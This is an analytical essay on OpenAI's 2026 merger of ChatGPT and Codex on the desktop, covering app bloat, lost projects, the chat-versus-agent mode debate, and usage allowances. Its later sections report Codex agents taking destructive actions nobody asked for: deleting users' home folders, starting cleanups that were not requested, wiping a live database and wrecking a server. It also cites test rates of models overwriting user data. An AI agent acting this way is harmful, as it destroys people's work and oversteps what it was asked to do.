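John Gruber's first complaint was about the new Mac app's size and its use of Electron. The old app was native and took up 159 MB. In Daring Fireball's *Today’s the Day OpenAI Fucked Up the ChatGPT Mac App* (2026), he put the new one at 1.5 GB.

Electron accounts for only part of the difference. The Codex app already used Electron and took up 724 MB, according to TidBITS, so the program doubled in size when it became ChatGPT. Engst thought the browser code from Atlas probably caused the increase.

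Disk space is also the least important part of this complaint, since most people would notice a slow app sooner than a large one. The evidence on speed is weaker, though. Michael Tsai, who blogs about Mac software, collected developers' reactions in *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (2026). In one of them, Tony Arnold described the app as slow and said it used a lot of memory. A user on OpenAI's forum said it often froze and was slow to open even the model menu. These are impressions from the first few days, without measurements.

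Gruber made a better argument earlier that week, before the launch, in a piece that Tsai put at the top of his collection. The native app could attach to a document open in another Mac program and read the user's changes as they happened. Gruber didn't think the feature existed on any other platform. A team using Electron can still write Mac-specific code, but it has less reason to, because the framework is designed to offer the same app everywhere.

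The developer Steve Troughton-Smith partly blamed Apple, arguing that it no longer gives clear advice on how to build native desktop apps, so other companies have little reason to invest in them. The old app also had flaws, including a copy-and-paste bug that annoyed people for some time in 2025. Pike wrote in *Why is ChatGPT for Mac So… Bad?* that being native is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a great app.

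Siegler disliked the change too, but said the app's design bothered him more. By 17 July, even Gruber was writing that complaining about Electron in the Codex app seemed "quaint" compared with what OpenAI had done with the names. They were probably right to treat design and naming as bigger problems than Electron, since Siegler would still have had trouble finding Chat in a native app with the same screens.

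### Missing apps and missing history

Gruber wrote on Daring Fireball that he had the old app on three Macs and never saw the prompt that should have led him to the new one. He downloaded the new app himself and ran the installer while the old app was open, but nothing happened. When he closed the old app and tried again, the installer replaced the old app and moved it to the Trash. He did not get an app called ChatGPT Classic and could not find a way to download one.

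Engst got Classic on one of his Macs, but when he tried to open it, macOS flagged it as malware and moved it to the Trash. He copied the app to a second Mac, where it became the new ChatGPT at first launch and set off the same warnings on the next attempt. He gave up without finding the cause. Someone who lost Codex and Atlas to a malware warning described a similar experience in *Is the missing Codex tab a bug or rollout issue?*.

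OpenAI soon offered a supported way to install Classic, but then the old app's update window failed for anyone who had ever installed the new ChatGPT. Clicking "Install Update" closed the old app and did nothing else, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (2026). Gruber compared the affair with New Coke, the 1985 recipe that led Coca-Cola to bring back the original as "Classic". The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which kept its original product going from the start, although some people found their copy in the Trash.

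Part of the trouble came from the way macOS identifies programs. Each has a bundle identifier, a hidden name that stays the same when the visible one changes. The new ChatGPT kept the Codex app's identifier, so macOS treats it and an old copy of Codex as two copies of one program with different contents. Addigy's *ChatGPT and Codex Desktop App Merger* explained this to the administrators who use its software to manage their companies' Macs.

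Addigy told these customers that OpenAI's documentation was a little confusing and didn't match what Addigy had seen. To keep things simple, Addigy's installer removed any leftover Codex app and put one copy of the new ChatGPT on each Mac, without keeping the old app as Classic. OpenAI had promised that nobody would have to move at launch, but an employee whose company used this installer could lose the old app anyway.

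The app's visible name caused a problem for developers who used Codex's command-line tool. Typing one of the tool's commands opens the current folder in the desktop app. The tool looked for a program named Codex, didn't find it, and downloaded the new ChatGPT under the name Codex, leaving the developer with two copies of the same app. *After the Merger* (2026), a guide for these users, gave a one-line workaround and said the move was otherwise seamless for most people, with their settings and projects intact.

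People who mainly used chat lost more. Their projects did not appear in the new app, and *Where did my ChatGPT projects go?* became a long thread on OpenAI's forum, with reports from Mac and Windows users. The projects were still on the website and in Classic, but one person rushed to request a backup. In *Why Remove Basic Functionality?*, another user describes searching for nearly an hour, convinced that all the work was gone. A notice in the app saying where to find the projects would have spared them most of this.

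Histories were also split within Work. At launch, tasks started on the web or a phone did not appear in the desktop app, and tasks started in the desktop app stayed on that computer. OpenAI explained this in a help article, which Gruber thought read more like a critic's review of the app than a guide to it.

The Mac user who had complained about the sidebar best explained why this mattered. The user sometimes needed Work to change files on the computer, which the website couldn't do. But Work in the desktop app started without any of the chats or projects the user had on the website. This weakens one of the better arguments for the redesign, that an agent inside ChatGPT can build on years of conversations.

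OpenAI fixed much of this within a week. Some people who posted later in *Where did my ChatGPT projects go?* still had no custom GPTs or Library in the new app, and one found their personal instructions empty and the memory setting turned off. Another user asked in *Could OpenAI clarify the long-term relationship between ChatGPT, ChatGPT Classic, and Codex?* whether OpenAI meant to keep chat and Codex histories permanently separate. The two histories were still separate in late November.

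### How widespread the anger was

Much of the criticism from ordinary users was about being pushed towards something they hadn't asked for. In *Time to say goodbye*, Manfred_Warmuth wrote that he had used ChatGPT professionally for years, returning to the same conversations after days or weeks to refine documents and revisit decisions. He wanted agents and tasks to supplement conversations, which he argued are sometimes the best interface. On Reddit, a customer who paid $100 a month and had five years of conversations asked OpenAI to make the classic layout the default. The company replied that it was working on the move from Classic and that people could run both apps side by side.

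*The Latest ChatGPT/Codex App Changes Are a Confusing, Unnecessary Mess* is a complaint by a user of both apps who thought combining them could make sense but objected to the names, the nearly identical icons and the lack of warning. The user had relied on the icons to tell the apps apart, and then watched the Codex icon turn into the ChatGPT one.

The verdict developers quoted most came from the YouTuber Theo Browne, who called the merger a "generational fumble". According to 爱范儿, Sottiaux replied that it might be a "generational run" and that traffic the day before had been twice the previous peak. GPT-5.6 had come out the same day, so people may have come for the new model and put up with the app.

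The staff of the technology newsletter Every had rebuilt much of their work around Codex, and they barely noticed the merger. Every's *The Urge to Merge (ChatGPT and Codex)* (2026) describes how its writer switched to Work during a meeting, kept drafting and searching files, and only later realised they had switched. That fits the new app's design, which was Codex with additions. Codex users who did object often objected to the name and what it suggested about the future. Troughton-Smith resented having his Codex app renamed and didn't want his chats near his work.

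It is hard to tell how many people shared these views. Gruber, Engst, Tsai and Troughton-Smith write about Apple products or develop software for them, and they care more than most people about how a Mac app should behave. Forums attract people with problems, and the complaint about names and icons, one of the most thorough, had 11 likes. One TidBITS reader, who had always used ChatGPT in a browser, asked whether a separate app had any advantage.

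The reports are much better evidence of what was wrong than of how many people minded. Users who didn't know one another described the same missing projects and the same pop-up on different computers. Sottiaux admitted within about a day that OpenAI had made chats and projects harder to find.

### The argument for two products

Gruber made the broadest objection on 17 July, after OpenAI had brought chat back to the front of the app. He wrote that about a billion people used ChatGPT and only a few million used Codex, because ChatGPT was "simple and focused and based on a single coherent concept", while Codex could do amazing things but was far more complicated. He argued that giving Codex the ChatGPT name would not make ChatGPT's users want it and would only make their simple app harder to find.

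He concluded that OpenAI should go back to two apps. It could add a ChatGPT tab to Codex and, if it wanted a shared brand, call the complicated app "ChatGPT Codex". Apple similarly has separate video and music apps for everyone (iMovie and GarageBand) and for professionals (Final Cut Pro and Logic Pro).

The user numbers are weaker evidence for this than Gruber thought. ChatGPT had a head start of more than two years, and OpenAI had built Codex for programmers, so Codex would have had far fewer users even if everyone liked complicated software. Codex was also growing fast. The failure of the 2025 agent mode is better evidence for his view, because OpenAI offered it to people who already used ChatGPT.

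The comparison with iMovie works well on one point, because separate apps don't have to lock people's work into one program. Apple lets people open an iMovie project in Final Cut Pro when they outgrow iMovie, and OpenAI could have let people move their work from a chat to an agent in the same way.

The video-editing comparison is weaker on how people choose between tools. Someone usually knows before starting whether they are editing a holiday video or a feature film, but a question to ChatGPT about flights can turn into a request to book one, which the person may not have planned. A single app would suit this better if it could tell when to bring in the agent, but Ambrosino had just conceded that OpenAI often couldn't tell which mode a person needed. In July, users of the combined app therefore had to deal with its complexity without getting its main benefit, which was having the app choose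 the right mode for them.

Gruber's other comparison was harsher. He imagined Apple replacing its Messages app with Xcode, its tool for programmers, renaming Xcode "Messages" and adding a tab for texting. This describes the name change on the Mac almost exactly. It also shows how odd the result was across devices, because the ChatGPT app on iPhone and Android was still the simple one. But it exaggerates how different the two products are, since many people were already using Codex for ordinary office work.

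After reading Gruber's argument, Siegler was drawn to the idea of offering a Pro version of ChatGPT alongside a simple one. He noted that OpenAI had more or less that arrangement before July, and he doubted that ChatGPT would have reached a billion users if it had started out like the new app.

Siegler's own comparison, with Netflix's Qwikster, is less apt. Netflix split one service into two and OpenAI did the reverse, so taken literally Qwikster is a warning against separate products. But both companies treated the product most of their customers used as a thing of the past. Siegler also pointed out that Netflix's customers suspected a ploy to raise prices, and that software is quicker to fix than a delivery business. OpenAI's customers could also keep the old product, Classic, at least if they still had a copy, and OpenAI was still supporting it in late November.

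Siegler's larger worry was that OpenAI was giving up on consumers, or planned to earn advertising money from them while it built for someone else. Meta and Apple were nearly ready to compete for them. He expected the new Siri to become the main chatbot for many Apple users, perhaps most, because it would already be on their devices and would finally be good enough. In May, he had warned that a service with several menus and drop-downs ends up like Microsoft Office, which may be fine for business but is "a nightmare" for consumers.

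The Mac app alone is weak evidence for this. Most consumers used ChatGPT on the web or on their phones, where they could still chat as before, and Siegler himself was waiting to see what OpenAI would do with the mobile app. Gruber had heard from people "adjacent to OpenAI" that its executives were obsessed with Anthropic and that its researchers had more influence than its product designers. His account is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's decisions to close Sora and put the engineer behind Codex in charge of ChatGPT.

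## Whether chat and agent work need separate modes

Gruber wanted OpenAI to go back to two apps, while Brockman and Sottiaux wanted a single ChatGPT that would handle whatever people typed. In July OpenAI released something in between, a program in which users chose Chat, Work or Codex before making a request. The disagreement is about whether the user or the software should make that choice.

Suppose someone planning a new kitchen asks ChatGPT what one usually costs. A week later they paste in quotes from three builders and ask which is the best value. Chat can handle both questions. Then they ask for a spreadsheet that compares the quotes line by line, and an email to each builder about whatever is missing. Those are tasks for Work, but the person never decided to switch from chatting to using an agent.

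### Reasons to keep them apart

The most concrete reason for separate modes is that a long agent job usually takes far more computing power than a single chat reply, because the agent calls the model again at every step. OpenAI therefore metered the two differently from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reported that Work drew on a pool of usage it shared with Codex and ChatGPT for Excel, and that a task's share depended on its size, its complexity and the model. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* adds that higher reasoning settings and longer inputs and outputs can use up the allowance faster.

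If the software chose the mode, a person could lose much of that allowance to a question they would have been happy to have answered in a paragraph. A switch makes them agree to the heavier use first, but this only helps if they know which mode uses more. In the first July desktop app, many people were probably typing into Work without realising it.

A separate Chat also lets people get quick answers, such as how long to boil an egg, without an agent drawing up a plan.

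Permissions are a weaker reason for separate modes than they seem. A company can turn Work off for its staff and leave Chat on, which is easy to explain and enforce. But Chat can also use connected apps, and people can book a restaurant table in Chat but not in Work. The risk comes when ChatGPT sends, changes or pays for something, and OpenAI can ask the user for approval at that point in either mode.

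Predictability is a better argument for separate modes. Every wrote that the success of the general-purpose apps from OpenAI and Anthropic will depend on how well they serve newcomers while preserving the control and reliability that power users expect. A salesperson who has spent weeks getting a Monday report right does not want ChatGPT to produce three sentences one week instead of the full report.

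### Reasons to merge them

The kitchen example is the main argument for merging the two modes. People often find out what they want by asking, so separate modes make them choose before they know which one they need. By the time they need the agent, the useful material is already in the chat, but they have to continue in the other mode.

With separate tabs, someone who never leaves Chat may also not learn that ChatGPT can make a spreadsheet. A combined mode could offer the agent when it would help, and so avoid the fate of the 2025 agent mode.

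All this depends on the software choosing correctly between chat and agent work, which by Ambrosino's account it often couldn't do in July. Starting agent work unnecessarily is the worse mistake. If ChatGPT starts an hour of it for someone who wanted a short answer, they lose time and some of their usage allowance, and the agent may have opened files it didn't need. Someone who gets a short answer instead of a spreadsheet can ask again and lose only a few seconds.

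A cautious design would therefore start in chat and offer the agent's help before using it. The user would still choose between modes, but they would do so when they know what they want, without having to know what "Work" means.

### The correction of 16 July

In its first big correction, OpenAI kept the modes and made them clearer. After admitting that it "didn't get everything quite right", the company put Chat back at the front of the desktop app on 16 July, a week after the launch.

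The app now opened with a box that read "Message ChatGPT", and Work became a second tab beside Chat, as it already was on the web. Siegler reported that projects, recent chats and temporary chats also came back. Codex stayed in a drop-down menu, and developers could make it the default. Priyadarshini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign* that chats now synced across devices. Only work in the cloud synced, although Siegler's impression was that everything did.

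Siegler, who had been one of the app's harshest critics, called it usable again, though he still found it bloated and missed GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model. He wondered why OpenAI had not noticed such obvious problems before launch, and guessed that the team had been too focused on cloning Claude's desktop app.

His reaction suggests that people minded the wrong default more than they minded having separate modes. The update put chat back at the front, with Work one click away, which was most of what he wanted. This is some evidence for keeping the modes separate, or at least for not rushing to merge them. But it comes from people who already knew they wanted to chat, and the update did nothing to help people who need an agent without realizing it.

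### Brockman's "zero tabs"

Brockman gave his view two weeks later in a video interview with the technology journalist Joanna Stern, published on her YouTube channel on 29 July. He admitted that the desktop app was "kind of a mess" (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’*). In the Chinese version of the interview at 凤凰网科技, he calls this a transitional stage on the way to "zero tabs". He said the Work tab might become part of ChatGPT by the end of the year.

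Brockman said "might" in an interview, and OpenAI had announced nothing, so it is fairer to treat his remark as a hope that included a date. Some later reports presented it as an intention.

He also said the tabs existed because OpenAI, which had first wanted to launch without them, decided to change the interface gradually so that it could take account of feedback, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI змінить ChatGPT після хвилі критики користувачів* (2026). That approach is reasonable for a product with so many users, but the app released on 9 July does not fit it well, because it put chat in the sidebar and sent everyone to an unfamiliar agent. The 16 July version was closer to a gradual change.

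Ambrosino's explanation seems more useful because it gives a condition for removing the tabs. If they exist because the software can't yet tell what people want, OpenAI should remove them once it can. OpenAI would only need to wait a while before removing them if their sole purpose were to let people get used to the change.

Brockman rejected the term "super app" and told Stern that OpenAI was building something closer to an operating system for AI. He imagined agents that report to their owner in the morning and ask for approval, so the owner only has to say yes or no. The owner wouldn't need to choose a mode, because the agent would bring the work to them. The dots OpenAI introduced in September come close to this, but for now they also give people one more place to make a request.

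### What happened to Chat in the meantime

Little in OpenAI's release notes that autumn suggested that the tabs were going away. On 22 September OpenAI brought GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Work and Codex, and said these models were separate from the ones in Chat. Chat got its own version of GPT-6 on 7 October, along with a feature called Intelligent UI.

With Intelligent UI, ChatGPT can mix text, pictures and interactive elements in its answers. It might show two products side by side, draw a diagram, or put a working calculator or bill splitter in the conversation. It can choose the format, and can still reply in plain text when that works best. The same release let GPT-6 start answering while it was still thinking or using tools, and add to the answer as it found more.

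Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got the update first, with GPT-6 Sol. Free and Go users began to receive it a day later with the smaller Luna model. The update works at every reasoning level from Instant to Extra High, but not with the Pro option. People who find the visuals distracting can reduce them with a setting on the web, according to OpenAI's notes for business customers.

OpenAI was clearly still investing in Chat. It added Intelligent UI to the Chat tab while leaving the models behind Work and Codex unchanged, which counts against the idea that it saw chat as a leftover. Intelligent UI also reduces the need for an agent, since the person with the three kitchen quotes can now get a decent comparison in the chat and may not want the spreadsheet.

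But Intelligent UI also requires ChatGPT to guess what sort of answer the user wants, much as a combined mode would have to. It is a good place to practise, since a wrong guess only gives the user an unwanted diagram.

On 16 October, OpenAI went further with an update for eligible Pro subscribers that effectively allowed agent work in Chat. GPT-6 Pro, the most powerful option in the Chat tab, became better at using plugins and tools to carry out tasks. It could also assign several agents to different parts of a task at once, while the user followed their progress in the conversation.

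The two tabs counted this work differently. Chat limited the number of GPT-6 Pro messages, giving Business customers 15 a month on the Standard plan or 50 a week on Premium. The Work tab used up an allowance according to the size of the job. Much the same task, given to agents in either tab, could therefore be counted in two unrelated ways, with no obvious benefit to anyone.

OpenAI kept developing Chat as its own product, but some of what it added was already in Work. That overlap makes the improvements to Chat weaker evidence for separate modes.

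### The end of ChatGPT Classic

In early November, people who opened ChatGPT Classic saw a notice that it would stop working on 30 January 2027. OpenAI told them their chat history would be in the new app and they could continue their conversations there, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将停用旧版ChatGPT Classic应用，合并聊天和工作标签页* (2026).

In July OpenAI promised that Classic would keep getting new models, but by November it hadn't had one in a while, as AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026) noted. Newer models came with features that only the new app offered, such as a choice of reasoning level, and 凤凰网 reported that this had made Classic less and less reliable.

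For almost seven months, desktop users would be able to choose between Classic, which was only for chat, and the app that combined everything. OpenAI could have compared how many stayed with each to learn which design people preferred, but it let Classic fall behind. Even if nearly everyone had left Classic by November, they may have done so just to get the newer models.

The shutdown also rules out Gruber's solution on the desktop, unless OpenAI changes its mind. People who want only a chat window will have to use the website or ignore the rest of the new app.

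### The combined test

At about the same time, OpenAI emailed users to say that it would begin testing Chat and Work as one experience in the coming weeks. Mangalam (2026), in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, said the aim was to let people ask questions and get things done without switching tabs. According to Europa Press' *OpenAI retirará ChatGPT Classic en enero* (2026), OpenAI promised in the email that people could explore an idea and then have ChatGPT carry it out in the same place. They could add files and plugins and ask ChatGPT to make a website or presentation or do a task on the web, while checking and guiding its work.

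This is nearly identical to the kitchen example, and it is the strongest part of OpenAI's plan. OpenAI was again following Anthropic, which in September had combined Claude's chat and Cowork in one "home" tab, where Claude offers tools suited to the request. The fact that two rivals made the same decision is only weak evidence that users want it, since both companies want more people to use agents and each watches the other closely.

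OpenAI left Codex out of the merger. It would remain a separate experience in the desktop app, although The Next Web reported that Brockman had written to staff in May about merging ChatGPT and Codex into a single experience "for all". The exception makes sense because a developer usually knows before starting that the job is programming, and wants terminals, code repositories and a view of what has changed. The person with the kitchen quotes wants none of these, even if the agent writes some code to compare the prices.

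*ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave* (Erard, 2026) reported on 2 November that the test had begun, but OpenAI had only announced it. Sottiaux said on 24 November that a small group of Pro subscribers now had the combined version. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), he wanted to learn from their feedback before a wider release.

### How people received it

Erard's headline predicted that the desktop app would be much better. Paying users were less pleased, mostly because OpenAI announced along with the merger that longer reasoning in Chat would share a single usage allowance with Work and Codex. Until then, a developer who had used up the Codex allowance could still paste code into Chat and have a reasoning model look at it. TechRadar's article on the reaction was titled *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. Some subscribers threatened to cancel, according to 虎嗅网's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防*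 (2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson said most people would not reach their usage limits more often, but a small number of heavy users might reach them sooner, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，重度用户或更快耗尽使用额度* (2026). Chats with Instant would stay unlimited and would not count toward those limits.

These complaints are about the price of the merger, and most of the people complaining had not used the combined interface, so they are little evidence of whether it works. A better measure would be how often it starts a long job the user didn't want, or gives a short answer to someone who needed the agent.

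The allowance and the interface are connected, though. While Chat and Work had separate limits, moving a request from one to the other would also have changed which allowance it used, so ChatGPT would have had to ask every time or surprise people. A shared allowance removes that problem. OpenAI could instead have left reasoning in Chat uncounted and counted usage only once an agent started work. Heavy users would surely have preferred that, but it would have given them a good reason to do as much as possible in Chat.

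Because longer reasoning counts toward the shared allowance and Instant does not, subscribers who watch their usage still have to decide beforehand whether a question deserves more than a quick answer. They will do this in the model menu instead of on a tab.

### Where things stood in December

At the end of November, OpenAI was still testing the combined version with selected Pro subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter*, wrote on 30 November that a broader rollout was due in December. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* (2026) named Plus, Pro and Business as the plans that would get the shared allowance then. The December date on OpenAI's support pages was for the allowance, but several reports also applied it to the interface. OpenAI could introduce the shared allowance on time and still miss the date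 when Brockman hoped to remove the Work tab.

OpenAI also redesigned its mobile app. It began rolling out the new version in November and extended it to more people around the start of December. The redesign was meant to make favourite features easier to reach and new ones easier to discover, according to Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT's new mobile UI draws complaints over navigation, customization, and more*. Users complained about the navigation, cluttered chat histories and problems with choosing a model, and some wanted to return to the classic interface but couldn't find a way to do so.

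Not all of these complaints are about modes, but any app that lists quick questions and long jobs together is likely to end up with a cluttered history. OpenAI acknowledged some of the complaints and hinted that it would bring back the dedicated new-chat button.

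## Usage limits, prices and damaging errors

The usage allowance had annoyed subscribers since July, months before OpenAI decided to count longer reasoning in Chat against it. Work and Codex shared the allowance, so someone who spent Monday on a big spreadsheet in Work could have no Codex usage left on Tuesday. Workspace Agents, an agent product for organisations, also used the same allowance.

### What a task uses up

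Agent tasks have no standard price. In a job like the sales brief, each call to the model can include much of what the agent has already read, so later steps often cost more than early ones. OpenAI says the model, reasoning level and speed setting also affect the cost. Two people who type the same request can therefore use very different shares of their allowance.

Just after the launch, Sottiaux said the same task can use 5 to 10 times as many tokens on Ultra, the highest setting, as on Medium, according to 爱范儿. If a salesperson's weekly allowance covered 40 briefs on Medium, it would cover four to eight on Ultra. With a brief scheduled every weekday, the salesperson might have nothing left by Friday for that day's brief or anything else in Work and Codex.

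The new model was supposed to make usage go further. Axios reported that Altman told CNBC GPT-5.6 Sol was 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding. He presumably meant compared with the previous model. The claim could mean that Sol needs 54% fewer tokens, or that it does 54% more with the same number, which works out at about 35% fewer. A job that used to take 100 tokens would now take 46 or 65, depending on the reading. Moving the model slider from Medium to Ultra would raise that to at least 230, which could cancel the whole gain.

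### The July complaints

Subscribers noticed within a day that GPT-5.6 was using up their allowance quickly. A blogger known as Chubby wrote that it did so faster than any earlier model, even on a Pro plan, and that there was no sign of the promised efficiency.

OpenAI's answer was roughly that people had chosen too high a setting for the model. Sottiaux recommended Medium for everyday work and Extra High for hard problems, and called Ultra "a beast" for people who didn't mind the cost. According to 爱范儿, another employee, pash, said that Sol on Medium already beat GPT-5.5 on Extra High, and admitted that OpenAI was still working out how to explain this.

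The advice was probably right for many people, who had kept their old setting and were using their allowance on reasoning they no longer needed. But someone who wanted a better answer would naturally move the new app's slider towards "Smarter", and that label didn't mention the allowance.

High settings don't explain every complaint either. In *Codex allowance for ChatGPT Business seats feels much less durable than Plus*, a Business customer replying to originis described asking Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, to summarise a project on the Medium setting. The request used 8% of the customer's five-hour limit, so about a dozen like it would have used the whole limit. A large project could account for this, since the model has to read the files before it can summarise them.

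In August, a Pro subscriber complained in *Codex limits spark frustration among subscribers* about hitting the limit for the first time in more than five months. The subscriber had been doing much the same work as before, sometimes on two or three projects at once, and denied using Ultra constantly. Individual reports like this show that people on ordinary settings had trouble predicting how much of their limit a task would use, but they can't establish that OpenAI changed how it counted usage.

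OpenAI's *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using Personal Analytics in ChatGPT Desktop* describes a settings page that shows the credits a person has used and has left. People can check their usage there after a task, but they still have to choose the reasoning level before it starts.

### Resets and the five-hour limit

Subscribers had a weekly quota and a limit on how much of it they could use in any rolling five-hour window.

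On 12 July, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI would suspend the five-hour limit, restore everyone's weekly quota to 100% and roll out changes to make Sol more efficient. Vaughan (2026) pointed out in *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool* that the shared allowance itself had not changed.

OpenAI granted more resets as it passed user milestones. It gave subscribers one reset to save for later, then restored their quotas twice more by 16 July, according to 虎嗅网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). The article joked that a Plus subscription was now almost as good as Pro. Sottiaux also offered $100 in Codex credits to the first 10,000 people who told OpenAI what they liked about Sol or why they had switched to it. This offer, worth up to $1 million in credits, is a reason to discount some of that week's praise.

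The resets were generous, but they made it harder to learn what a normal week's allowance would cover, especially for people who started using Work in mid-July.

OpenAI restored the five-hour limit for Plus on 25 August and again reset subscribers' weekly usage the same day. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*, Sottiaux said the limit spreads demand on OpenAI's computers more evenly and protects new or casual users, some of whom had accidentally used up a whole week's quota in one long session.

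Both reasons are plausible, though the second means that the suspension hurt some of the people it was meant to please. But the limit is a poor fit for an agent that OpenAI advertises as able to work for hours, because a Plus subscriber with one big job a week may have to stop partway through and wait, or buy credits. The Pro plans stayed exempt, although Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported that OpenAI might bring the limit back for them in a couple of months.

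### Prices and allowances from September

On 29 September OpenAI introduced Pro 500, a $500-a-month plan with the largest usage allowance of the Pro plans. It was also the only Pro plan with Ultrafast, a faster version of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Ultrafast uses the allowance at eight times the standard rate. Once the allowance runs out, users pay for Ultrafast with credits at six times the standard rate.

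Plus subscribers could use Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, in Work and Codex only up to a limit, after which they had to buy credits. Pro subscribers could use their full allowance on it.

The same day, OpenAI reopened the $200 plan, Pro 200, to new subscribers and told existing ones by email that their allowance would fall. The price stayed the same. A month later, on 29 October, OpenAI cancelled the cut. Subscribers who still had the higher allowance kept it, and OpenAI doubled the allowance of those already on the lower one to match. It also doubled the allowances of Pro 100 and Pro 500 and raised Business Premium's, according to its release notes.

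An older price list suggests that OpenAI wanted usage on its two Pro plans to be proportional to price. In May, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* set the normal Codex allowance at five times that of Plus on the $100 plan and 20 times on the $200 plan, so customers who paid twice as much got four times the usage. If those ratios still held in September, the cut would have reduced Pro 200 to 10 times Plus, exactly double Pro 100. The October changes also made the ratio two to one, with Pro 100 at 10 times Plus and Pro 200 at 20 times. OpenAI would then have reached the ratio it wanted by giving Pro 100 customers more instead of giving Pro 200 customers less, which is much easier for customers to accept.

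The October increase did not include Plus. From December, longer reasoning in Chat was due to count towards the shared allowance on Plus, among other plans, and OpenAI had not announced any plan to enlarge the Plus allowance.

Business customers have more ways to control the bill. When a seat's included usage runs out, the customer's credits can cover further use, and administrators can set monthly limits, according to OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business*. They can also have OpenAI top up the credits automatically, which is convenient but risky without a limit.

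From April, Business customers could buy Codex-only seats with no fixed fee or usage limits and pay for the tokens they used. OpenAI stopped selling these seats on 24 June, two weeks before it launched Work, according to its *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). Customers could keep the seats they already had.

OpenAI said on 29 September that for one month Dots would not count towards the allowance, and that it would then announce terms for each plan. As of 30 October, its release notes still did not include those terms.

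Those terms matter more for a dot than for other agents, because a dot can start work its owner never asked for. It also runs on Astra, which OpenAI says may use up the allowance faster than GPT-5.6 Sol. If dot usage counts toward the allowance the way Work usage does, a dot could use up overnight the allowance its owner needs in the morning. A separate limit for dots would prevent this.

### Matt Shumer's Mac

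A few people lost much more than their usage allowance. On 10 July, the day after the launch, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He was using Codex on Ultra for a cleanup task when one of Ultra's agents, assigned to review, ran a command to delete his home folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process, but only after it had deleted a lot, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026).

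Codex was also in full access mode, which removes the sandbox that normally restricts the files and network connections its commands can use. As a result, nothing in the software prevented the wrong command from affecting the files.

Sottiaux explained the cause about a week later, after OpenAI had investigated what he called a handful of reports. Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, without the sandbox or auto-review. The model tried to use the name $HOME for a temporary working folder. On a Mac or Linux computer, $HOME already refers to the user's home folder, which holds their documents, photos and settings. When the model tried to delete the temporary folder, it deleted the home folder instead.

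The mistake is easy to make because an agent's change to $HOME in one command may not carry over to the next command or to another agent. A command to delete $HOME that would have been harmless with the changed value can then delete the user's real home directory. Ultra may have made this more likely by dividing the job among several agents, though Sottiaux did not say so.

OpenAI accepted that this should not happen even when a user has turned the protections off. It promised to give the model new instructions, do more to encourage users to choose safer permission settings, and add safeguards to the software around the model. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported that a full account of the cause would follow within days.

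OpenAI had released a fuller fix by 20 August. Codex now checks what a deletion command will remove before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites The Decoder. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system names such as $HOME and gave the models further safety training.

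OpenAI also removed a way to turn on full access by accident, which makes its July explanation look less complete. Some of the people Sottiaux described as running Codex without protections may not have known they were taking that risk, although the description makes it sound like a choice.

### Other losses

Joey Kudish, a developer, had a similar experience. Sol finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for. It gave another agent a wrong or incomplete folder path, and that agent started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish had backups and recovered, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

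The Brazilian developer Bruno Lemos lost data from a live database when Sol ran tests that erase data on it instead of on a test copy. The mix-up over $HOME can't explain this loss, and checking which folder a command will delete would not have prevented it.

Codex had deleted people's files before the redesign. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking an earlier model to remove unnecessary files from a project folder. The model instead started deleting files across the whole C: drive and removed about 700 GB, possibly including college work.

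A more recent complaint involves GPT-6 Sol, which reached Codex in September, after the fix. lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex, when asked to restart a server, wrecked the software that starts and manages the server's programs, at a cost of more than $10,000. Both the account and the figure come from this one customer. The model was set to Medium, so Ultra was not the cause.

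All these cases involve Codex, where people give an agent the most freedom. Local Work could in principle make the same mistakes, and cloud Work could still damage a document in a connected service.

### What OpenAI measured before the launch

OpenAI had tested for this kind of carelessness by having models complete a task in a workspace where it had planted a user's changes and data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the new score as slightly lower, but overwriting rose from 12% of cases to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. Terra avoided it in 81% of cases and Luna in 73%. Sol both finished the task and left the user's data alone in 44% of cases, the same as GPT-5.5.

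The test is deliberately hard, and ordinary use should go much better. However, OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting data, while for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, so that the model could be careful and still act more independently. That change may have mattered. New instructions were among the first things OpenAI added after the July deletions, which looks like a partial return to the old method.

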